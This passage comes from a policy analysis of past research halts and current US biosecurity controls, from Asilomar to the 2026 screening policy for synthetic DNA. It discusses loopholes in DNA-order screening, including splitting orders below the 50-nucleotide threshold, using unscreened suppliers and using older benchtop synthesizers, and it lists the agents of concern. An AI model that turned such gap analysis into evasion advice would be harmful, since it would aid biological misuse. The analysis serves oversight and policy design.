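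The participants lifted only part of the halt, having used the seven months to replace the letter's rough list of deferred experiments with a more considered one. Experiments with animal virus DNA, which the letter had asked scientists to defer, could now go ahead at the second-highest level of containment, in most cases with weakened hosts. Experiments with toxin genes remained on hold. The participants also deferred two types of experiment that the letter had not singled out: copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

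The NIH committee responsible for turning the principle into rules first met the day after the conference, but the agency did not issue its guidelines until 23 June 1976. Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by that spring the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". Goodwill had been enough to stop the experiments for seven months, but it was weakening after nearly two years.

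The guidelines applied to institutions that took NIH money, and other federal agencies soon adopted them. Private companies could still ignore them. By Talbot's count, members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. In 1980 the NIH added a procedure for companies that chose to comply.

### Relaxing the rules

The guidelines needed revision within six months, according to Fredrickson, but the NIH had not included a procedure for revising them. They stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. In June 1977 experts at a workshop agreed that the usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Rules that reflected this took effect only in January 1979, after public hearings, 170 letters of comment and a long review by government lawyers.

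The new rules exempted many experiments, lowered the required containment for others and allowed anyone to propose a change. Officials then amended them about every three months. In January 1980 they lowered the physical containment for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The guidelines were still in force decades after the original fear had faded. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards and asked for responses by 19 October.

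Talbot reported in 1983 that researchers had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without anyone demonstrating an actual hazard. The halt therefore probably prevented no disaster, but that does not make it a mistake, because nobody could have known this in 1974 and it delayed only a small part of the field by a few months. It is harder to defend the rules that stayed stricter than the evidence warranted for years. A revision procedure could have shortened that period considerably.

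### Who and what Asilomar left out

The Asilomar statement is about accidents. Berg and colleagues do not mention that someone might deliberately use the new methods to cause harm. Containment offers little protection against a person who works in the laboratory or can read the published method. Part of the reason for the omission is that, as Imperiale and Casadevall note, biologists had little precedent for worrying about misuse, especially since the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention had outlawed biological weapons in 1972.

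The participants did defer work with toxin genes and dangerous pathogens, which an attacker might well want, but they did so because they feared an escape. Better containment would have removed their reason for deferring the work without reducing the risk of misuse. The narrow agenda presumably made it possible to reach agreement in four days, but it left biologists with no procedure to follow when the mousepox and poliovirus papers appeared a generation later.

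The public had little part in the meeting either. The organisers invited lawyers to advise on legal and ethical questions and 16 journalists to report on it, but scientists wrote the recommendations. The NIH committee that drafted the guidelines originally consisted of 14 scientists. When its chairman telephoned Fredrickson in December 1975 to say the guidelines were ready, Fredrickson dismayed him by wanting to hold a public hearing first.

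Fredrickson held the hearing in February 1976, and the committee took on two lay members that year. By the end of 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes or public health. The usual reply to the complaint, that the public did get a say, is therefore fair, but this happened only after scientists had decided that the work should proceed and had drafted the rules for it.

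In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to recombinant DNA experiments in the two highest containment classes at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, while a board of seven residents studied the problem. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions.

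The Cambridge board is good evidence that laypeople can judge this kind of research if they have enough time. It also suggests that including laypeople at Asilomar would not have changed the rules much. Leaving out other scientists may have done more damage. Fredrickson writes that the molecular biologists who drafted the guidelines especially lacked advice from experts on infection, who knew better how unlikely K-12 was to start an epidemic. In this case, a field that judged its own work without enough outside help was too cautious.

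### Bird flu, 2012 to 2013

The bird flu pause grew out of a dispute about publication. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed draft papers on the ferret experiments from the laboratories of Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka. The board recommended publishing the papers without the details that would help someone misuse them, but Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that it had no legal power over the journals.

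*Science* and *Nature* said they would agree only if somebody found a way to give the missing details to public health officials and others who needed them. The WHO then held a meeting where the participants, almost all influenza researchers, recommended full publication. In March 2012 the board's members learned that the papers would fall under export controls if they were cut, and that sharing the details selectively was not feasible. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, who were on the board, this effectively forced a yes-or-no decision. The members voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

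Both papers appeared in full a few months later. The compromise failed largely because nobody had already set up a way to share sensitive results.

During this dispute, on 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on any research leading to H5N1 viruses that were more transmissible in mammals. The pause also covered experiments with live strains that already spread between ferrets. It bound only the signatories, who had only each other's word that they were complying.

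Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013), in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu*, later wrote that they had paused the work to allow time to explain its public health benefits, describe the measures that made it safer, and let organisations and governments review their policies. Researchers could achieve the first two aims by talking to people. Only the third could lead to a refusal to allow the work, and it left each government to decide what to examine. None of the three required an independent comparison of the risks and benefits.

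The signatories extended the pause when the 60 days ran out. That October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012) that some countries had now met the conditions and that researchers with official approval should resume. They cited national reviews. In the Netherlands, government advisers considered the enhanced BSL-3 conditions at Fouchier's laboratory still appropriate. Canada's public health agency had decided that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people required the highest level of containment. The two countries set different standards for closely related work, but either decision allowed research to resume in the country that made it.

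On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists declared the pause over. But they told colleagues not to restart in countries that had not yet set conditions for the research, Breindl (2013) reported in *Post-Discussion, Scientists End Voluntary Avian Flu Moratorium*. Japan and the United States were still reviewing their policies. The NIH had funded both ferret studies, so Kawaoka had to wait. Fouchier planned to restart his non-NIH-funded work within a few weeks.

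In WFDD's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*, Fouchier said that American officials might take another one, two or three years, and asked, "So, how long do you want us to wait?" The US government issued its framework for funding the work 29 days after the pause ended. Fouchier could not have known the exact date, but a senior NIH official said at the time that he expected the framework within several weeks.

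The pause led to closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the precautions, according to a *Nature* editorial quoted in CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). But the editorial regretted that there was still no independent analysis of the risks and benefits. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to end the pause "premature and irresponsible" for the same reason. He complained that scientists and funders with a stake in the research had dominated the meetings about it.

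Michael Osterholm, a member of the NSABB, trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to do the work safely. He worried that less careful laboratories might copy it, a problem that a pause by the original researchers could do little to address. He thought there were still untried ways to limit the details to people who needed them.

Ebright's complaint about conflicts of interest is justified, since the people who judged that the pause had served its purpose were those who wanted to resume. Even an honest group cannot correct an optimism that all its members share. But they had stopped voluntarily, and governments took much longer to agree on anything, so the alternative in January 2012 was probably no pause at all.

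### The funding pause, 2014 to 2017

A series of accidents at US government laboratories revived the debate in 2014. The laboratories shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated samples of a mild bird flu with H5N1. The incidents showed that even the country's leading laboratories made serious mistakes, although none involved viruses modified to cause a pandemic.

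Scientists organised into two groups. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks and benefits had been objectively assessed. Scientists for Science replied that researchers could do such work safely and that its unexpected results made risk-benefit analysis difficult. However, some people signed both statements, according to Imperiale and Casadevall.

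On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) announced a pause on new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause applied to all influenza viruses, including mild ones. Researchers could still study natural strains, isolated genes that could not form an infectious virus, and computer models. Although only the health department had funded the ferret experiments, the pause covered every federal agency, so researchers could not take a paused project to another agency for funding.

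The government treated work in progress less strictly. In answers published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said it had stopped the relevant work under contracts but had asked researchers with grants to pause voluntarily. A scientist who had just received a grant could therefore have continued for some time without breaking any rule. The government also encouraged researchers with other sources of money to stop, but could not make them.

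The NIH asked the leaders of the 18 projects it had first identified to assess whether the pause applied to their work. This made sense as a first step because they knew the details best, but it also gave them the first chance to argue that they were exempt. The funding agency had the final say in unclear cases.

A project covered by the pause could still get an exception if the head of the funding agency determined in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein points out that "urgently" excluded necessary work that could wait for the new policy. The test was strict on paper, but the researcher applied through the agency's own staff and its head decided, so officials were judging the urgency of research they had already chosen to support.

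The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Officials intended to finish in under a year, with six months for expert advice and three months to write the policy, but they took 38 months. The National Academies held public symposia in December 2014 and March 2016, Gryphon Scientific delivered its risk assessment in April 2016, and the NSABB made its recommendations that May, 19 months into the pause. The government took another 19 months to act on them.

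In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such projects case by case. Imperiale and Casadevall wrote a few months later that there was still no consensus on whether the value of some experiments justified the risks. But the government had required only a policy to end the pause, not agreement among scientists. That was probably wise, since requiring agreement might have kept the research on hold indefinitely.

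### Setting the work to be done during a halt

A halt is most useful if people learn something from it that helps them decide whether to resume. This can be difficult when the dangerous experiments are also the best way to study the danger. *Trust in Science*, an article on the ban on human germline editing, quotes Philippe Kourilsky, a participant at Asilomar, who asked how anyone could determine the reality "without experimenting…without taking a minimum of risk". The article also describes how the Asilomar scientists tried to get around this problem.

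Weakened bacteria gave the Asilomar scientists a way to end the moratorium, because they could study recombinant DNA in hosts that were unlikely to survive an escape. The NIH also supported experiments to measure the risks directly. In 1977 opponents sued to block one of these experiments, but the court ruled for the government in March 1978. Had the opponents won, the government could not have collected evidence that could have justified either stricter or looser rules.

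Bird flu researchers had no equally convenient solution. Recombinant DNA experiments usually work just as well in a weakened host, but the ferret researchers wanted to study transmissibility, the property that made the virus dangerous. Nobody can ethically test whether such a virus spreads between people. Researchers could still have used a halt to gather better evidence on related matters, such as how often laboratory workers become infected and how well protective equipment works. The 2012 signatories did not make resuming their research conditional on any such work, and Gryphon's assessment during the funding pause had to rely mostly on existing measurements.

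This difference probably explains much of why the recombinant DNA dispute faded while the influenza dispute continued. The Asilomar scientists organised their halt well, but they were also lucky that they could answer their question safely. Anyone planning a halt should ask at the outset which finding would justify resuming the research, which would justify a permanent ban, and whether researchers could obtain either one while the experiments are on hold.

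### Choosing when a halt ends

The three halts differed in how long they were meant to last and who could end them.

| Halt | Planned length | Actual length | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Until the hazards were better understood or controlled, with a meeting early the next year | 7 months for most of the experiments | Scientists, by agreement at an international meeting |
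| Bird flu | 60 days | 1 year, and longer in countries that had not set conditions | The researchers who had signed |
| US funding pause | Under 1 year | 38 months | The US government |

A fixed end date is easy to understand and makes researchers more willing to stop. But if the date arrives before anyone has settled the question, researchers must either resume anyway or extend the halt, which weakens confidence in the next date. People who want to resume also have little reason to help with a difficult assessment if they only have to wait.

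A halt that lasts until someone meets a condition can go on too long, because opponents of the research gain from every delay and busy officials may put the matter off. The 2014 pause had a target date, but the government faced no consequences when it missed it.

A combination would limit both problems. An independent body could have a deadline for reporting on specified questions, after which the people in charge would have to vote publicly on whether to lift the halt, renew it for a fixed period or replace it with permanent rules. If they failed to vote, the halt would either lapse after one short extension or continue until they did vote, depending on which mistake would be worse. Continuing the halt seems safer for an experiment that could start a pandemic, but letting it lapse seems better when the worst result is a contaminated laboratory.

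The length of a halt matters more when it is voluntary. Suppose ten laboratories agree to stop, and each has a 1% chance every month of resuming. The chance that at least one has resumed is about 50% after 7 months, 70% after a year and 98% after 38 months (computed). The 1% figure is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a voluntary halt should be short or give way quickly to binding rules, as Fredrickson's experience in 1976 also suggests. The 2014 pause could last much longer because researchers who needed new federal money could not restart merely by changing their minds.

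### Choosing who may lift it

The unilateralist's curse can return when it is time to decide whether to resume, even if everyone honours the halt. The bird flu researchers let work restart in each country as soon as its government had set conditions, so the country most favourable to the research could restart first, whatever Japan or the United States eventually decided. Requiring every country to approve would have let the slowest one hold up the rest. Requiring approval from a majority of the affected countries, or from an international panel that they all accepted, would avoid both extremes, but no such body existed in 2013.

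The people who decide should also not depend on the research for their careers or budgets. They still need advice from those who do, since outsiders may misjudge which experiments are dangerous, as the molecular biologists did when they wrote rules for *E. coli* without enough help from experts on infection. The Cambridge board, for example, heard specialists at length and then decided for itself.

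Exceptions need the same independence, because each one ends the halt for some researchers. In 2014 it would have been better to send requests to officials outside the agency that funded the project. The government already had a model in its 2013 framework for bird flu. Under that framework, the health department reviewed proposals above the level of the funding agency, partly to reduce conflicts of interest, as Epstein explains. Publishing the number of exceptions and the reasons for them, with sensitive details removed, would also let outsiders see whether officials were applying "urgently necessary" strictly.

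## Running targeted controls: review, containment, materials and publication

When a halt ends, dangerous research usually resumes under controls on individual projects. Different people apply these controls at different stages, and each control misses things that another might catch. Suppose, for example, that a virologist at an American university wants to know why some bat coronaviruses enter human cells more easily than others. She plans to apply for an NIH grant, order synthetic genes from a commercial supplier, make altered viruses in her laboratory and publish her results.

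Since July 2026 she has also had to ask whether the work is dangerous gain-of-function research, which cannot receive federal funding. We assume it isn't, because she expects the altered viruses to be no more dangerous than natural ones. Most of the controls depend on whether she is right.

### The researcher's own assessment

The virologist knows the project best and can redesign it before anyone spends money on it. For about a decade, American policy gave researchers like her two lists to check, one of fifteen agents and one of seven outcomes. The DURC policies of March 2012 and September 2014 covered research that a federal agency conducted or funded, if it used a listed agent and people could "reasonably anticipate" that it would have a listed outcome. The 2012 policy relied on the funding agencies to find such projects, and the 2014 policy gave researchers' institutions a role in reviewing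 them.

Godbold, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification*, reproduce both lists. Eight of the fifteen agents are viruses: highly pathogenic bird flu, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, Ebola, Marburg, foot-and-mouth disease, rinderpest (a cattle plague) and the two forms of smallpox. The others are the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague, tularaemia, glanders, melioidosis and botulism, and the botulism toxin itself. The outcomes of concern were that an experiment would:

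- make the agent or toxin more harmful;
- defeat immunity or a vaccine without a medical or agricultural justification;
- make the agent resist drugs or other countermeasures, or evade detection;
- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- change which hosts or tissues it infects;
- make a host population more susceptible to it;
- recreate an eradicated or extinct agent.

The bat coronaviruses are not among the fifteen agents, so the DURC policies would not have covered the virologist's project, whatever it produced. They would not have covered the mousepox experiment either, even in an American laboratory. Godbold and colleagues match that experiment to three of the seven outcomes, but mousepox is not on the list of agents, although officials wrote the policies a decade after the mousepox paper appeared.

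Britain's three largest funders of life-sciences research use the same list of outcomes but apply it to every organism. This closes the gap but requires many more researchers to predict what their experiments will do.

Such predictions are often unreliable. The mousepox researchers wrote that their result "came as a complete surprise and was totally unexpected", but Godbold and colleagues cite a later argument that earlier research had "fully predicted" it. Both may be fair descriptions, since a team looking for a contraceptive vaccine has little reason to search the literature for signs that its work might make a virus deadlier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the rules for having no standard for what someone should "reasonably anticipate". Without one, two conscientious researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same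 experiment.

A researcher whose risk assessment was wrong usually learns this from an unexpected result in the lab. By then the virus exists, and she may be the only person who knows about it.

### Review at the institution

The university's institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews the project next. Its members can visit the laboratory and ask who will do the work, which helps them notice untrained staff, unsuitable equipment or the lack of a plan for treating an infected worker. They are less able to judge whether a hostile group could use the results because, as Lev and Samimian-Darash argued, that judgment depends on information that intelligence agencies hold.

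The committee also has a conflict of interest. A university that refuses a project may lose the grant, and committee members may later need their colleagues' approval for their own work. These pressures do not mean that a committee will approve something dangerous, but they add to the problem of shared optimism when a field reviews its own work.

A project could satisfy ethics committees and still endanger people outside the laboratory. American institutional review boards protect research participants, and a laboratory study of viruses has none. Even when a study has participants, under federal rules boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the risks they consider. Animal research committees focus on the animals' welfare.

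The NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 would strengthen local committees in some ways and reduce their work in others. The current guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. The draft would cover laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves natural disease agents, toxins, prions, or genetically modified organisms other than plants. An institution would have to assure the NIH in writing that it will comply. The assurance would need the NIH's approval and would last four years.

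One or a few committee members could approve some lower-risk projects on behalf of the whole committee, which the current rules forbid. A comparison by NIH (2026) lists work that would qualify, including research on well-characterised cell lines and on genetically modified microbes in the lowest risk group. Delegating approval makes sense if it gives the full committee more time for hazardous projects. It also makes the first classification more important, since a project wrongly placed in a low-risk class might get only one reviewer.

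Under the draft, any institution that receives NIH money would have to apply the policy to all the research it covers, including projects that a company or foundation pays for, according to the NIH notice. The virologist therefore could not avoid the policy by finding a private sponsor and staying at her university, though she could by moving to a company that takes no NIH money. The requirements would start six months after NIH publishes a final version.

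Failures of local review are hard to see from outside, because a committee that asks poor questions issues the same approval letter as one that asks good ones. The draft would require committees to use a standard template for their minutes, which would at least make it easier to compare how they reach decisions.

### Review by the funder

A funding agency can compare the virologist's proposal with hundreds of others and has no stake in her university's income, but it has a stake in the research programme it has chosen to support. When the health department ended the 2014 funding pause, it tried to correct for this by adding a review above the agency.

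The department's 2017 framework covered projects the department was considering funding if people could "reasonably anticipate" that the work would make a potential pandemic pathogen deadlier or more transmissible. Unlike the DURC policies, the framework had no list of agents, so it could have covered a bat coronavirus.

The department's reviewers, however, saw only the projects that the funding agency referred to them, which were no more than a handful. Perhaps very few projects qualified, or perhaps the agency read the framework narrowly. The second explanation is possible because the NIH had identified 18 projects for the 2014 pause, even though that pause covered only three groups of viruses.

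Godbold and colleagues describe a case that supports the less favourable explanation. In 2014 EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, proposed modifying coronaviruses to assess their risk of starting a pandemic. The NIH decided that the framework did not apply, because it did not expect the modified viruses to be more transmissible or virulent in people. Some of the modified viruses later made mice with human-like receptors sicker than the original strain did, and critics blamed the NIH for missing the danger.

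Godbold and colleagues go further and say that the project's stated goal was to produce more dangerous viruses. This seems too strong, since they also describe the goal as evaluating the risk. A result in mice also doesn't establish that a virus would be worse in people. But the case shows that a funder can be wrong about what an experiment will produce, and that under this system such a mistake kept the project away from reviewers who might have corrected it. Godbold and colleagues contrast the funder's decision with that of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which rejected a similar proposal from the same organisation. They don't say whether DARPA rejected it for safety reasons, and unless it did, the rejection is weak evidence of better judgement.

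In May 2024 the White House issued a single policy to replace the DURC policies and the 2017 framework. It divided hazardous research into two categories. Institutions and funding agencies would review the first, DURC, which now covered a much longer list of agents. The second, research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, also needed review by the federal department above the funding agency. The policy applied to every federal funder of such work, whereas the 2017 framework had applied only to the health department.

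On 5 May 2025, the day before this policy was due to take effect, an executive order required officials to replace it. The July 2026 policy followed. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that it would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for assessing and reporting high-risk work, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). American researchers have therefore had to learn several sets of rules within a few years. No version of the merged system has run long enough to show whether it finds dangerous projects more reliably than the old systems did.

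Adding reviewers also has limited benefit because the researcher, the committee and the funder all work from the same description of the experiment, which the researcher wrote. If each independently missed half of the dangerous projects, one in eight would get past all three. But if a fifth of dangerous projects look harmless to anyone who reads the description, and each reviewer independently misses half of the rest, 30% would get through. Two more reviewers would lower that only to 22.5%. The later controls are valuable partly because some of them do not depend on anyone having predicted the result.

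### Containment

Containment can protect people from a virus that turns out worse than expected if the laboratory's precautions exceed what the expected virus would require. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL). At BSL-1, staff work on an open bench with microbes that rarely harm healthy adults. BSL-2 adds restricted access, and cabinets for procedures that could release droplets. BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious disease through the air, so staff handle them inside cabinets, and ventilation draws air from the corridor into the laboratory. BSL-4 is for the most dangerous agents, especially those with no treatment or vaccine, and staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves in sealed cabinets.

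Microbes have their own scale of four risk groups, separate from the biosafety levels that describe laboratories. The virologist would normally start from the natural virus's risk group and then adjust the containment for her planned experiments. This works badly when the modification is the main source of danger. A bat virus that has never made anyone ill could look low-risk until somebody alters it. The NIH asked for comments on this problem in its draft, including whether risk groups are still a useful starting point for modified agents.

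Careful experts can also disagree about the containment level, as those in Canada and the Netherlands did over bird flu. A higher level can hold back research, because few institutions have a BSL-4 laboratory and working in a sealed suit is slow.

The draft policy would change who may lower the level and who hears about accidents. The table, based on the NIH's comparison, lists the main differences.

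| | Current NIH guidelines | Draft of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering containment | The NIH must approve every case | The NIH must approve the first request for agents in the two highest risk groups, and the committee decides for risk group 2 |
| Incidents at BSL-3 and BSL-4 | Institutions report actual or potential exposures immediately | Institutions report every incident |
| Incidents at BSL-2 | Institutions report clear exposures immediately | Institutions report those that need treatment specific to the agent, beyond first aid |
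| Public access to reports | On request, under freedom of information law | On the institution's website |

At any level, institutions would also have to report possible laboratory infections, releases that could endanger the community, and breaches of the rules, such as starting work without approval.

Putting every report online would be an improvement for outsiders. They could read about minor accidents that the NIH would no longer receive, and institutions would have to use a standard form. However, somebody would need to collect the reports from hundreds of websites to learn how often a type of accident happens. Publicity may also make staff less willing to report mistakes. The minor cases seem worth keeping, since Canada's records of them showed how often human error plays a part even in low-risk work.

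Doctors can discover a containment failure by tracing a worker's infection to the laboratory, but they may never make the connection if the illness resembles one already circulating. As the Asilomar rules showed, containment deals with accidents and does little against deliberate misuse.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

When the virologist orders synthetic genes, the supplier can ask who wants them and why. Jason Gammack, the chief executive of a DNA supplier, describes the usual procedure in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares the order with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

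The second step is necessary because nearly all the matches will be harmless. Suppose one order in a million is dangerous, and the software flags 99% of dangerous orders and 1% of harmless ones. It would then raise about 10,000 false alarms for every dangerous order. These rates are illustrative, but checking false alarms costs money and delays customers. Gammack says that suppliers sometimes have to turn away revenue, and a competitor that skips the checks may win the order.

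Screening catches people who would never go before a biosafety committee, including a lone attacker with no grant or university. It misses threats that do not resemble anything in the database. Gammack worries that AI could redesign a dangerous sequence so that it keeps its function but no longer looks like the original. Screening also offers little protection against a researcher like the virologist, who has a good reason for her order and may be wrong only about what her altered virus will do.

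If a DNA supplier's screening misses a dangerous order, the failure goes unnoticed until someone misuses the DNA, so the only safe way to discover such failures is to test suppliers deliberately. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts how a *Guardian* reporter did this in 2006 and received parts of the smallpox genome by post. Those parts were far from a complete virus, but the supplier should have questioned the order.

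Voluntary screening had begun by then. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the poliovirus synthesis of 2002, after which private groups developed screening software that suppliers could choose to use. The federal government published guidance for suppliers in 2010. A later version from the health department (HHS, 2023) recommended that screening eventually extend beyond listed organisms to any sequence known to help cause disease.

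In 2024, the White House's science office made this advice a condition of funding. Under its framework, researchers with federal life-sciences grants could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. Suppliers had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, but could choose their own software, according to the Center for Health Security's (2025) instructions for suppliers. In May 2025, the executive order that halted the merged research policy also required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

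The framework was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026, when suppliers would have to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resembled nothing on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that officials had still not issued the promised guidance on how to do this eleven days before the deadline. A replacement arrived three weeks after the deadline.

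### The American DNA policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also known as NSTM-6. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from government-certified "Adherent Suppliers". The same applies to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory.

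The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) campaigns for stronger biosecurity law, and its *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier must do to qualify. The supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test suppliers by trying to get past their defences. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, adds that the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department.

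Researchers with federal money already had to buy from suppliers that screened under the 2024 framework. The new policy adds stronger penalties and independent verification of suppliers, which had largely vouched for themselves. An institution that breaks the rules can now lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud by people it pays. NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against her whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing, though it may also discourage researchers from admitting that they bought from a noncompliant supplier.

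*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, says the government will phase in these duties over 340 days, a period that would end in October 2027.

The rule binds buyers with federal funding, such as the virologist, and affects suppliers only if they want those buyers as customers. Private laboratories, companies and hobbyists without federal funding don't have to comply, and nothing obliges a supplier that serves only them to screen orders. According to NTI, the policy's text says officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but provides no means of enforcing this.

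That is a serious gap in a control intended to stop deliberate misuse. Even if nine in ten suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Suppliers that screen everyone to keep their federally funded customers will narrow the attacker's choice. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks that access to the American market may even lead foreign suppliers to screen without an international treaty. This is plausible for large companies that sell worldwide, but much less so for small ones with only local customers.

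The biologist Kevin Esvelt, quoted in the *Science* report, welcomes the policy but points out that an attacker could split an order into pieces shorter than the 50-nucleotide threshold and buy them from different suppliers. Someone would have to compare orders across companies to detect this. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says people can also modify existing DNA without synthesizing it from scratch.

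Benchtop machines could have made supplier screening pointless, because their owners do not need to order from a supplier. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines, so many will remain in laboratories without this protection.

NIST may also lack the money to do all this, because its duties depend on available funds. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts the money will arrive in time. Without adequate testing, certification could become another way for those being certified to vouch for themselves.

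### Voluntary rules or a law

People have disagreed for years about whether suppliers need binding rules. *Double-Edged DNA*, an older essay in Issues in Science and Technology, favoured voluntary guidelines because regulations are slow to write and hard to update as technology changes. Events have partly supported this view. The White House issued its 2026 policy 15 months after the executive order's deadline, and the 2024 framework nearly reached its stricter phase without instructions for following it.

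Mandatory rules are slow, but voluntary ones put careful companies at a disadvantage. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a summary of a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, describes screening as a collective action problem, because careless competitors can undercut companies that pay for checks. That explains why some suppliers want regulation. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of several AI companies signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Established companies may also benefit if compliance costs keep new competitors out, so their support does not settle how strict the law should be.

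Bills in both houses of Congress would close much of the gap. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills into a law covering every supplier, whether or not the customer has federal funding. A future administration could revise the current policy on its own, but it would need Congress to repeal a law.

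A law could keep the technical details out of the statute and let NIST update them. That would answer most of the older essay's objection without making participation voluntary for companies.

### Review by journals

Suppose one of the virologist's altered viruses infects human cells far better than she expected. She has followed every rule, and nobody has fallen ill. She writes a paper, and an editor has to decide whether to publish it.

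Journals can catch hazardous results that nobody foresaw, and they also see research done without federal funding. In February 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals published a joint statement that a paper should be changed or not published if its potential harm outweighed its benefit to society. They did not specify how to compare harm and benefit, and they defended the principle that papers should contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work.

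Editors seem to have stopped very few papers. The best-known disputes since the statement concern the 1918 influenza virus, the ferret experiments and the new strain of botulism. Journals published the papers in all three cases, and only the botulism paper left out a sequence. Editors can refuse a paper without leaving a public record, so the true number may be higher. An author whose paper is refused can also send it to another journal.

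Most papers on dangerous microbes deserve to be published, so the rarity of refusals doesn't prove that the system fails. But an editor is poorly placed to refuse a paper. She receives it late, she has no laboratory in which to check how dangerous the result is, and the reviewers who understand it best usually come from the author's field.

A journal's mistake may not be noticed for years. If someone uses a published method to cause harm, investigators may never learn where the idea came from, and if editors withhold something useful, nobody can count the discoveries other scientists missed. The virologist could improve the odds of a good decision by telling her committee and funder about the result before she writes the paper, while few people know the details and all three can still discuss what to leave out.

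## Writing the definition of what is forbidden: the 2026 United States policy

The virologist in the last section could apply for a grant only because we assumed her work was not dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Since July 2026, that classification has determined whether an American scientist can receive federal money for an experiment. The officials who wrote the definition had to decide which experiments to forbid, including ones nobody had proposed yet, and word it so that thousands of other people could apply it.

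### Boundaries by organism, experiment and outcome

A list of organisms, such as the 15 agents in the 2012 dual-use policy, is the easiest boundary to apply because anyone can check it quickly. But it misses whatever its writers did not think of, as the 2012 list missed mousepox and bat coronaviruses. Used alone, it would also cover harmless work, such as testing how well a disinfectant kills anthrax bacteria.

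A rule can instead name a type of experiment, such as joining DNA from different species. That covers organisms nobody thought to list, but scientists can often get the same result another way. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, points out that the bird flu researchers drew on the natural tendency of flu viruses to mutate as well as on known molecular biology. A ban limited to genetic engineering would not cover a project that relied only on natural mutation. Rules about techniques also unintentionally restrict a lot of safe research. The recombinant DNA guidelines restricted work with *E. coli* K-12 for years, although the strain was harmless.

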